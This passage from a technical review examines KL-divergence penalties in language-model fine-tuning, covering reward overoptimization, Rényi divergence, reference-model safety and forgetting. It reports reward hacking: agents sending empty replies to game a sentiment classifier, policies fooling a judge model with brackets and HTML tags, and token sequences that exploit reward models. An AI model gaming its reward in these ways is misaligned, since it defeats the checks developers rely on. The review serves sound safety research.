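At a threshold of 5,000, a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats is enough to raise the mean reward from 2 to 12. If the reward were Gaussian, the same divergence could raise the mean by at most 0.14 standard deviations. If the true utility of a response lies between 0 and 1, this policy's average utility differs from the reference model's by at most 0.001. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

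In the theorem, "catastrophe" means that optimization achieves nothing. The policy with a mean reward of 12 behaves almost exactly like the reference model, so it isn't dangerous unless one response in a thousand can do great harm. But the same mathematics applies to harm, so where harm has a heavy tail, as financial losses do, a policy with a tiny KL divergence can have an arbitrarily large expected harm.

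The theorem also doesn't show that training will find such a policy. With a heavy-tailed reward, the tilted optimum doesn't exist, because its normalizing constant Z is infinite for every β. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL would more likely both grow without limit under an ordinary penalty, and that utility might grow too. They are more pessimistic about a cap on the KL or a controller that targets a fixed KL. In their toy model, a policy that has reached its KL limit gains more from making its rare exploits more extreme than from answering well.

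A bounded reward rules out this failure, so it can't occur with a verifiable reward of 0 or 1. Clipping an unbounded reward would also prevent it, but might introduce a new error. For example, an agent that trades stocks for a clipped reward has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming enormous.

#### What the tested reward models looked like

Kwa and colleagues also prove a result in favour of the KL penalty. If error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as the penalty weight β goes to zero.

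They tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference model, Starling's scores also looked approximately normal. Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences with high scores.

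The best sequence scored 2.2377, compared with 0.3329 for Llama's usual output, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.70. A policy that writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copies Llama has a KL of 0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70), or 13.35 nats, and gains 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or 0.019, in reward. Keeping only the best one in 600,000 of Llama's own responses would use about the same KL and gain far more, so exploiting this sequence would be an inefficient way to raise reward. Kwa and colleagues make this point with a gain of 0.02571, which results from adding the two scores instead of subtracting them, and the corrected figure makes their point slightly stronger.

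This is decent evidence that these two models don't have the heavy tails the theorem requires. KL regularization could still fail for them, because independence between error and utility matters as much as the tails. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall even though the errors were probably light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and utility explains it.

Their counterexample has a utility that follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero for very good and very bad responses, but for those with a utility between −1 and 1 it is normal with a variance of 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet almost all the highest proxy rewards go to mediocre responses with a large error. As selection becomes stricter, the average utility approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (They give the limit as 0, but selection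 still favours the best of the mediocre responses.)

### Rényi divergence as a remedy

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order α above 1:

D_α = ln E[(policy(y)/reference(y))^(α−1)] / (α − 1),

where the average is over the policy's responses. As α approaches 1, this becomes the reverse KL. At α = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the policy's average probability ratio minus 1. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, the quantity that a quantilizer caps. The order therefore sets how heavily the measure weighs large ratios. At order 2, a budget of 1 nat lets a one-in-a-million event reach 0.13%, compared with 9.5% for KL.

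In the Pareto example, the four policies in the table have KLs between 0.0011 and 0.46 nats, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 3.3 nats for all four. Moving the exploit further into the tail reduces the KL but not the Rényi divergence.

Limiting Rényi divergence also changes the optimal policy, which multiplies each response's reference probability by (reward − t)^(1/(α−1)), where t is a reward threshold, and rescales. At order 2, doubling a response's distance above the threshold doubles this multiplier, whereas exponential tilting could increase it thousands of times. The drawback is that every response with a reward below t gets zero probability, including any that the reward model underrated.

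Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the gain in mean reward finite if the reward is sub-Weibull. A reward is sub-Weibull if its probability of exceeding x falls at least as fast as an exponential of some power of x, which allows tails heavier than exponential ones but excludes the Pareto distribution. The bound on the gain is loose and permits a gain of more than twice the reward's scale even at zero divergence, so it is of little use for choosing a divergence limit.

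The method was tested on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO. The proxy reward was raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps the ranking of responses but stretches the tails, and a separate reward model supplied the gold reward. With a KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed. With the method at orders from 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. A second experiment, in which the policy attacked a reward model with meaningless token sequences that the reward model overrated, showed the same contrast at orders 2 and 4.

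The setup of the comparison somewhat favours Rényi. The penalty's coefficient was 1 in every run, and Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL, so the Rényi runs had a stronger penalty as well as a different one. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to create the heavy tails themselves. The token attacks are better evidence for the method, because their extreme scores came from a real reward model's mistakes.

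### A reference model that only imitates

A better measure of divergence doesn't help if the reference model isn't safe. Developers usually trust certain people's behaviour, train a model to imitate it, and then measure the divergence from the imitation. As in the coin example, a policy can have a small divergence from the imitation but an infinite divergence from the trusted original. Cohen and colleagues argue that the gap will tend to appear where it does the most harm.

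Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It starts with every computable model of the demonstrators' behaviour, gives each a prior weight of 2^−L, where L is the length of the model's program in bits, and updates the weights as it observes the demonstrators. Its predictions are the weighted average of the models' predictions.

Any of these models has a second version that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, then switches to maximizing reward. Both versions make the same predictions until the event, so data from before it cannot change their relative weight, which depends only on the length of their programs. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the second version keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. When the event happens, the imitator still assigns about that much probability to a sudden change to reward maximization, even if no demonstrator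 would ever behave that way.

A policy that makes the switch is therefore within about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, of the imitator. If Δ were 100 bits, a divergence of 69 nats would cover the switch and everything the policy did afterwards. This bound doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrators were or how long the policy continues to act. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

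The theorem matters less for a single short response, because the Δ bits must describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions, and a budget of 10 nats is only about 14 bits. It matters more for an agent that acts for a long time, whose total budget can be large even when the budget per action is tiny. Nobody has estimated Δ for a real language model, and such a model is only a rough approximation of the ideal imitator.

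Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance, the largest change in any event's probability, would be worse than limiting KL. Under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

#### The silent teacher

To test whether real models allow this, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without instruction tuning, generated the student's lines and also served as the reference model. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, scored from 0 to 1 by a small classifier. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. A fixed KL penalty proved hard to tune, so they designed the agent so that it could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation. They trained three agents with a budget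 of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

The agents with a KL budget of 20 nats learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to send empty replies too, which the classifier gave a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the agents' first few empty replies. Once the transcript contained several empty lines, the reference model assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing added almost no KL. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the agents could follow the same strategy only part of the time.

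GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimized teacher.

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against reference | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against reference | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a pattern that appears in one of 22,000 conversations appear in all of them. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent is probably further from the people who wrote the training data than from the model that imitates them. This is a judgment about how people behave, since nobody can measure the divergence from them directly. The experiment supports the idea that imitators assign some probability to simple, unhuman behaviour and that reinforcement learning finds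 it, but it doesn't test the claim that reward maximization in general is simple enough to exploit.

The agents also show why total KL matters more than the average per token. In longer conversations with the same total KL, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, because the agent had already used the KL needed to change its behavior and had more time to benefit from the change.

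#### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any candidate model that is still plausible given the data. Where the candidates assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the reference model asks a human for help.

If the true demonstrator is among the candidates, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the demonstrator, so any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. The imitator gives zero probability to anything the demonstrator would never do, so a policy with finite KL from the imitator must avoid it too.

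This repairs the premise about the reference model, but a small divergence can still make rare mistakes common. If the demonstrator makes a dangerous mistake one time in a million, a policy 1 nat away could make it 9.5% of the time. The method also needs people to answer its requests for help, though these requests become rarer over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

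### Similar choices with different outcomes

Even with a trustworthy reference model, a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety, because KL compares what the two models do at each step, not the consequences. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump. A policy rewarded for low costs gives slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

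No penalty on the average divergence between action distributions can guarantee against harm in every environment, whether it uses KL, chi-squared or another measure of the same type. For any such penalty, there is provably an environment in which the penalized objective improves while the true reward falls. One proposed alternative is to compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted.

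The proof uses an agent that can stay in a good state or leave for a bad one from which it can't return. Suppose the reference policy leaves with a probability of 1% per step and the new policy with 2%. The KL at each step is only 0.004 nats, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted time spent in the bad state rises by a third. If the probabilities are instead 0.1% and 0.2% and the discount factor is 0.999, the KL per step falls to 0.0004 nats, but the discounted time in the bad state still rises by about a third.

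However, the total KL until the agent leaves is about 0.2 nats in both cases. The event inequality therefore still limits how much outcomes can change, as long as K is the total for the whole episode. This limit is crude, because harmless variety in the agent's actions adds as much to the total as a dangerous change does.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in simulators and on a chatbot. The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty strength, and higher is better.

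| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |

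The ordinary KL penalty prevented disaster in every case, but in the glucose and pandemic tasks it did so only by keeping the policy from improving on the reference. The penalty on occupancy allowed real gains. Changing what the penalty compares mattered much more than replacing KL with chi-squared, whose advantage on the chatbot is within the variation between runs. Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

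The chatbot experiment has no separate results for occupancy measures because the two approaches are equivalent there. When a model writes a single response, the state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL between occupancy measures then equals the sum of the token-level KLs, apart from discounting. They expect the two to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, where many different texts can lead to the same outcome, such as a deleted file.

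#### What chi-squared guarantees and what it costs

Chi-squared has a theoretical advantage over KL. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r under the reference policy, and the new policy raises the proxy by g standard deviations. The true reward then rises by at least

[g − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

standard deviations, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. The reason is that the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain has a variance of 1 − r², and χ² limits how far its average can shift. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of 0.375. A proxy gain of 0.5 gives −0.125, which guarantees nothing useful.

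Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*) instead train policies against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their guarantee is rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²), which gives 0.46 for the first of these cases. In five environments, their policies had better worst-case rewards than the earlier method's.

Both guarantees need an estimate of r, which depends on the unknown true reward. They also exclude any policy that enters a state the reference policy never visits, because the correlation puts no limit on how bad such a state might be. Occupancy measures are harder to compare than token probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' states apart and use its output to estimate the divergence, so the penalty's accuracy depends on that network. Someone must also decide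 what counts as a state. Kwa and colleagues point out that using KL on occupancy measures does not solve the problem of heavy tails.

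## Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Even when the reward is correct, fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks that the fine-tuning did not target. This is called forgetting. For example, a model fine-tuned on chemistry questions may get worse at writing code. Developers would like to predict forgetting from the fine-tuning run itself, because a general-purpose model has more abilities than anyone can test.

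Shenfeld and colleagues think divergence can predict forgetting. Their "empirical forgetting law" is that forgetting depends on the forward KL, KL(reference || policy), averaged over prompts from the new task, rather than on the reverse KL in training logs. The law is surprising because a policy fine-tuned on chemistry could match the reference model exactly on chemistry prompts and still write gibberish on all others. The law can therefore only describe a regularity in how networks respond to ordinary training, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

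### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, stronger models wrote the example solutions. For a fourth task, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator. They measured forgetting in the language models on six benchmarks of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and coding, and in the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

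Settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, so the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. With GRPO, the old benchmark scores hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, those scores fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

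Across the language models, a quadratic function of forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the errors of the fit average zero. But the errors of any least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, so the remaining variation could also come from real differences between runs.

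### Rival predictors in a small network

The closest fit between divergence and forgetting comes from the digit-parity classifier described earlier. During pretraining, this three-layer network also learned to recognize items of clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Because the network was small, they could collect about 500 runs and checkpoints per method. The table shows how well a quadratic function of each measure predicted forgetting.

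| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Output probabilities, Euclidean distance | 0.56 |
| Activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Activations, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

Results from SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve of forgetting against forward KL. Results from two arbitrary ways of labeling the SFT data also fell on this curve, even though one labeling gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting only weakly, which matters because many methods for reducing forgetting work by limiting those changes. Even the Fisher-weighted measure was weak, although it uses data from the old task to give more weight to parameters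 that affect the network's outputs on that task.

Reverse KL came within 0.03 of forward KL in a toy experiment, the only one in which Shenfeld and colleagues made this comparison. Their statement that no other measure approached forward KL therefore overstates its advantage over reverse KL.

Forward KL also has a drawback as a measure of unwanted change. It grows without limit as a policy stops making mistakes that the reference model made. Suppose the reference model succeeds 10% of the time. The closest policy that succeeds 99% of the time has a reverse KL of 2.2 nats and a forward KL of 3.8 nats. At 99.9%, the values are 2.3 and 5.9 nats. Two runs can therefore differ by 2 nats of forward KL just because one makes fewer of the old mistakes.

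### Two tests of cause

A correlation across runs doesn't show that divergence causes forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the divergence directly. For the digit task, they could calculate the always-correct label distribution closest to the pretrained network's, which is the filtered model from earlier sections. For an image of a 4, it removes the odd labels and keeps the network's relative probabilities for the even ones. SFT on labels sampled from this "oracle" distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning and gave the best trade-off of any method. In another test, SFT on labels from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off.

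These tests give good evidence that SFT does not inherently cause more forgetting. What the network learns to output matters more than the training algorithm. But the tests don't isolate KL. Oracle labels require less change of every kind, including smaller gradients, and any of these differences could explain why the old task is preserved. Both tests also used only the small network, which chooses among ten labels.

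A language model can approximate the oracle by sampling its own responses and discarding the incorrect ones. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested such a method, called Self-SFT, by sampling five responses per prompt from the initial model and training for two epochs on the correct ones. After training on general-knowledge questions, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost an average of 35 percentage points on other tasks. Its forward KL was also large, at 39 nats, so this result doesn't contradict the law. A target close to the reference model evidently doesn't guarantee that training will end close to it. Here, the model probably overfitted the few responses it saw instead of learning the distribution they came from.

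Their counterpart to the distillation test had better results. SFT on responses collected during a GRPO run produced slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO.

### Why training on the model's own responses changes less

The two main differences between reinforcement learning and SFT are that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own current responses, and training can lower the probability of incorrect ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task. An on-policy method that only reinforced correct responses behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that also used incorrect responses, taken from another model, behaved like SFT. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy with much less KL divergence.

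Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on arithmetic puzzles, SFT raised accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered scores on other tasks by 36.4 points, while GRPO raised accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on other tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. SFT also forgot little or nothing when the model generated new training responses at the start of each epoch, which takes much less compute than generating them at every step.

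The theoretical explanation in "RL's Razor" applies to rewards of 1 or 0. At each step, the policy samples responses and only the correct ones are kept. These follow the always-correct distribution closest in KL to the current policy, and the update moves the policy toward that distribution. But in SFT, the target can be arbitrarily far from the current policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating the selection and update leads to the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting point, among those the model can represent.

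The proof makes strong assumptions:

- The set of possible responses is finite.
- The policies form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features plus a normalizing constant, and every response has a positive probability.
- Some policy in the family is always correct.
- Each update fits its target exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family. Taken literally, the assumptions also conflict, since a policy that gives every response some probability can't always be correct if any response is wrong. The theorem makes sense only as a statement about a limit.

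The assumption about exact updates matters in practice. If "no" and "ask a pharmacist" again both count as correct answers to the medicine question, the closest always-correct policy keeps their odds at 39 to 1. But if the parameters are one score per response, a policy-gradient step raises the score of each correct response in proportion to its current probability, which pushes the odds of "no" above 39 to 1. A real model showed the same tendency in GX-Chen and colleagues' number task, where nearly every run collapsed to one of two equally good answers. The theory therefore gives a good reason to expect on-policy training to produce less divergence, but not the least possible.

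The theorem is about reverse KL, while the forgetting law is about forward KL. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Denser ≠ Better* that this mismatch is harmless for the ideal policy, because the same policy minimizes both at any fixed success rate between 0 and 100%. The two directions can still rank other policies differently.

### A correlation of 0.52

Chen and colleagues also tested the law itself, using forward KL estimated from 100 examples of each new task. The table gives the KL in nats, followed by the average loss in percentage points on other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety datasets.

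| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT on a larger model's responses | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
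| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

The correlation between KL and loss across these 18 runs is 0.52, so a straight line in KL explains about 27% of the variation in loss. The logarithm of KL may be a fairer predictor, because the KLs range from 0.4 to more than 1,000 nats, but using it raises the correlation only to about 0.62.

In every row, GRPO has both the lowest KL and the smallest loss. This agrees with the law, but anyone who knew which run used GRPO could have made the same prediction. Comparing the two kinds of SFT is a harder test, and the run with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six rows. Chen and colleagues conclude that the relationship isn't fully understood.

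A KL threshold from one task or model doesn't apply to another either. On the knowledge task, Qwen lost 14 points at 3.0 nats, while Llama lost only 0.3 points at 4.1 nats. On arithmetic, Qwen lost less than 1 point at 34.9 nats. Response length may explain some of this, since the arithmetic figures are probably so high because they are totals over long texts. Dividing by length might bring the figures for the two tasks closer together, but it couldn't correct the ranking of the two SFT runs within a row, because forward KL averages over the initial model's responses, which are the same for both.

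The two papers' results can be reconciled because they compared different kinds of runs. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one language model many times on each task, varying the learning rate and other settings, so many of their comparisons were between similar runs. Chen and colleagues compared a few very different runs across two models and three tasks. Forward KL seems to predict forgetting well when the model and task stay the same and the runs cover a wide range of KL, and poorly otherwise.

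### Old and new behaviour as a mixture

SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which may seem odd given what each method minimizes. SFT minimizes forward KL relative to its training target, which encourages the policy to cover the whole target and so might be expected to preserve more of the old behaviour. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes reverse KL, which lets the policy concentrate on part of the target.

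Chen and colleagues studied this in a simulation with one bell curve for old behaviour and another for new. When the policy was a single bell curve, forward KL caused slightly less forgetting than reverse KL, as expected. By the time the policy had learned the new behaviour, its overlap with the old had fallen by 0.64 with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL. When the policy had two bell curves, forward KL moved probability away from the curve covering the old behaviour, and the overlap fell by 0.12. Reverse KL shifted the second curve toward the new target and left the first largely intact. But when the new target was further away, reverse KL also caused forgetting.

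Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn this picture into theorems. Let β be the share of the policy's probability on old behaviour, and suppose that old and new outputs never overlap. The forward KL from purely new data to the policy is then

ln(1/(1 − β)) + KL(new data || the policy's new component).

The first term is 1.39 nats when β is 0.75, and only lowering β can reduce it. The optimum is β = 0, even if the policy already represents both behaviours perfectly. If a fraction λ of the training data shows old behaviour, the old behaviour's share at the optimum is also λ, so 10% old data preserves a 10% share.

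The analysis of reverse KL uses a target that already contains some old behaviour, and the optimal model keeps that behaviour in the same proportion as the target. Training also disturbs an already correct old component very little if the old and new behaviours are far apart. The disturbance comes from outputs that could belong to either component, and the bound on their probability is proportional to exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at 8.

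These theorems explain only part of how real models forget. The two objectives have different targets, and minimizing reverse KL to a target containing only new behaviour would also eliminate the old behaviour. A KL penalty does put old behaviour into the target, but GRPO caused little forgetting even without one. The mixture also has no prompts, so raising the probability of new behaviour lowers the probability of old behaviour. In a language model, chemistry and coding prompts have separate distributions over responses, and learning one affects the other only through shared parameters. The theory better explains how a model loses alternative answers to the same prompt than how it loses unrelated skills.

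### Self-distillation and the law as an assumption

If on-policy data were enough to prevent forgetting, on-policy self-distillation should prevent it. In this method, a model generates a response, and a copy of the model that is also given a correct solution or feedback provides target probabilities for every token. Wang and colleagues compared one such algorithm, SDPO, with GRPO by training Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn.

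SDPO learned faster at first. After the mathematics stage, its accuracy on competition problems had risen from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. After all four stages, SDPO's accuracy on these problems had fallen to 34.4%, and its accuracy on tool use was 9.9%, down from the original model's 48.9%. A version whose teacher followed the student's parameters more quickly collapsed after the third stage. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

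Wang and colleagues' explanation starts from the policy that reaches a given success rate with the least reverse KL. They prove that the reverse KL of a policy matching the teacher's targets exceeds this minimum by that policy's KL from the minimal policy. This is the same identity that underlies the binary divergence, with the extra terms written token by token. A teacher given one particular solution will favour its method and formatting, which adds divergence without raising the success rate. To link extra divergence to extra forgetting, they assume the forgetting law in the form that more forward KL at equal success always means more forgetting. Chen and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that assumption.

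The theorem doesn't show that SDPO has more excess divergence than GRPO, since any policy other than the minimal one has some. The experiments don't show it either. Wang and colleagues found larger changes in SDPO's weights and in the embeddings of its responses, but they didn't report the KLs. SDPO's learning rate was also ten times GRPO's, which could account for some of the forgetting. The results do show that a model trained on its own responses can still forget badly.

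### Which abilities are lost

A single KL value for a run can't show which skills got worse. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics alone with SDPO, its accuracy fell by 7 points on logic puzzles and 4 on graduate-level science questions but rose by 3 on tool use. Across their single-task runs, accuracy tended to fall most on tasks moderately similar to the training task, while it mostly improved on very similar and very different tasks.

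In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on news or biomedical documents and found a different pattern, in which the models lost most on the skills that had improved most since pretraining. For Qwen 2.5 7B, training on news cut accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 50% to 24%, close to the 27% it scored before instruction tuning. In the same run, its score on a broad reasoning benchmark, which instruction tuning had barely raised, fell by only 1.4 points. Across benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 for three of the models and 0.56 for the fourth. A developer can use this pattern to decide what to test first, without measuring KL.

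They also checked the forgetting law with two of the models. The correlations between KL on the training documents and losses in instruction following or mathematics ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. All four correlations were positive for news, and three of the four were negative for biomedical text, where the models forgot less. Each correlation uses only six training methods, so it would need to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. These results are too limited to refute the law, but they don't support it in a setting where developers might want to use it.

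Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that KL should be measured on the old tasks' prompts instead. They use Pinsker's inequality again to prove that the drop in average reward on an old task is at most the range of its reward times √(K/2). Here K is the forward KL per response on that task's prompts, measured from the model as it was after learning the task. KL on the new task's prompts gives no such bound unless the two sets of prompts are similar.

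They trained vision-language models on five recent reasoning tasks in sequence. The table compares the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy just after learning each task with its average after all five.

| Method | Just after learning | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO, KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
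| GSPO's successor in the study, CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT here too, but the model still forgot a lot. The ordinary KL penalty helped this model somewhat, though it brought no consistent gain across the three sizes tested. CPO, the method Luo and colleagues propose, restricts the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks. It greatly reduced forgetting, and its KL on the old tasks was also much lower than GSPO's. Luo and colleagues cite the penalty's weak effect as evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues, but the language-model reinforcement learning runs behind the forgetting law had no KL penalty.

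Measuring KL on old tasks requires prompts from those tasks, and a developer who can also score the answers can measure forgetting directly. However, *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that a change in benchmark score combines lost knowledge with improvements carried over from the new task, so a stable average can hide losses. A score can also fall because the model has adopted the new task's answer format. Forward KL is best used to choose which checkpoints from similar runs to test, with each old skill scored separately and particular attention to skills from earlier post-training.

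## Divergence as a sign of progress

Developers who train models to reason or use tools often see divergence as a sign of progress, whereas researchers who study forgetting treat it as a drawback. A model has to diverge from its reference model to learn something the reference rarely did, so penalizing divergence may also penalize learning.

Part of this argument follows from earlier results. The event inequality sets a minimum divergence for any rise in a success rate, and the tilting formula gives how far the rate can rise under a given penalty. When a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, the optimal policy's log-odds of success equal the reference model's plus 1/β. With β = 0.1, a reference success rate of 1% rises to 99.6%, and a rate of 0.01% rises to 69%, but a rate of one in a million rises to only 2%. A penalty that is harmless on most of a training set can therefore still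 prevent learning on the hardest problems.

A policy can diverge from the reference model without learning anything useful. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 72.9% with a reward that checked the final answer, but fell to 1.9% when a small language model judged the answers instead. In similar runs, the policy fooled the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. By the event inequality, the improvement required a KL divergence of at least 0.26 nats per response, and the collapse required at least 0.39.

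Divergence doesn't track progress closely, even in a successful run. Lambert shows the log of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained with GRPO, a verifiable reward and no KL penalty. Over about a million responses, the reward kept rising, while the KL from the reference model rose at first and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this pattern healthy.

### Training without the penalty

Several developers of large reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3. Lambert adds GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and Kimi K3, which was trained without a KL penalty or a reference model. Lambert says the same of the earlier Kimi K2, but Ackermann and colleagues list it among the models that kept a penalty. They could both be right if K2's training penalized movement away from the policy that generated the current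 batch, which is a KL-like penalty without a fixed reference.

The usual justification is that verifiable rewards are much harder to overoptimize than learned reward models. In the GSM8K experiments, the same penalty had opposite effects under the two kinds of reward, which supports this. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

| Source of the reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
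|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Answer check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points under the answer check. It more likely slowed or interfered with training than capped what the model could learn. A correct answer earned a reward of up to 2 and β was 0.05, so the optimal policy's log-odds of success would be up to 40 higher than the reference model's. Such a policy would answer almost every problem correctly. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune β for these experiments, so a weaker penalty might have reduced the score less.

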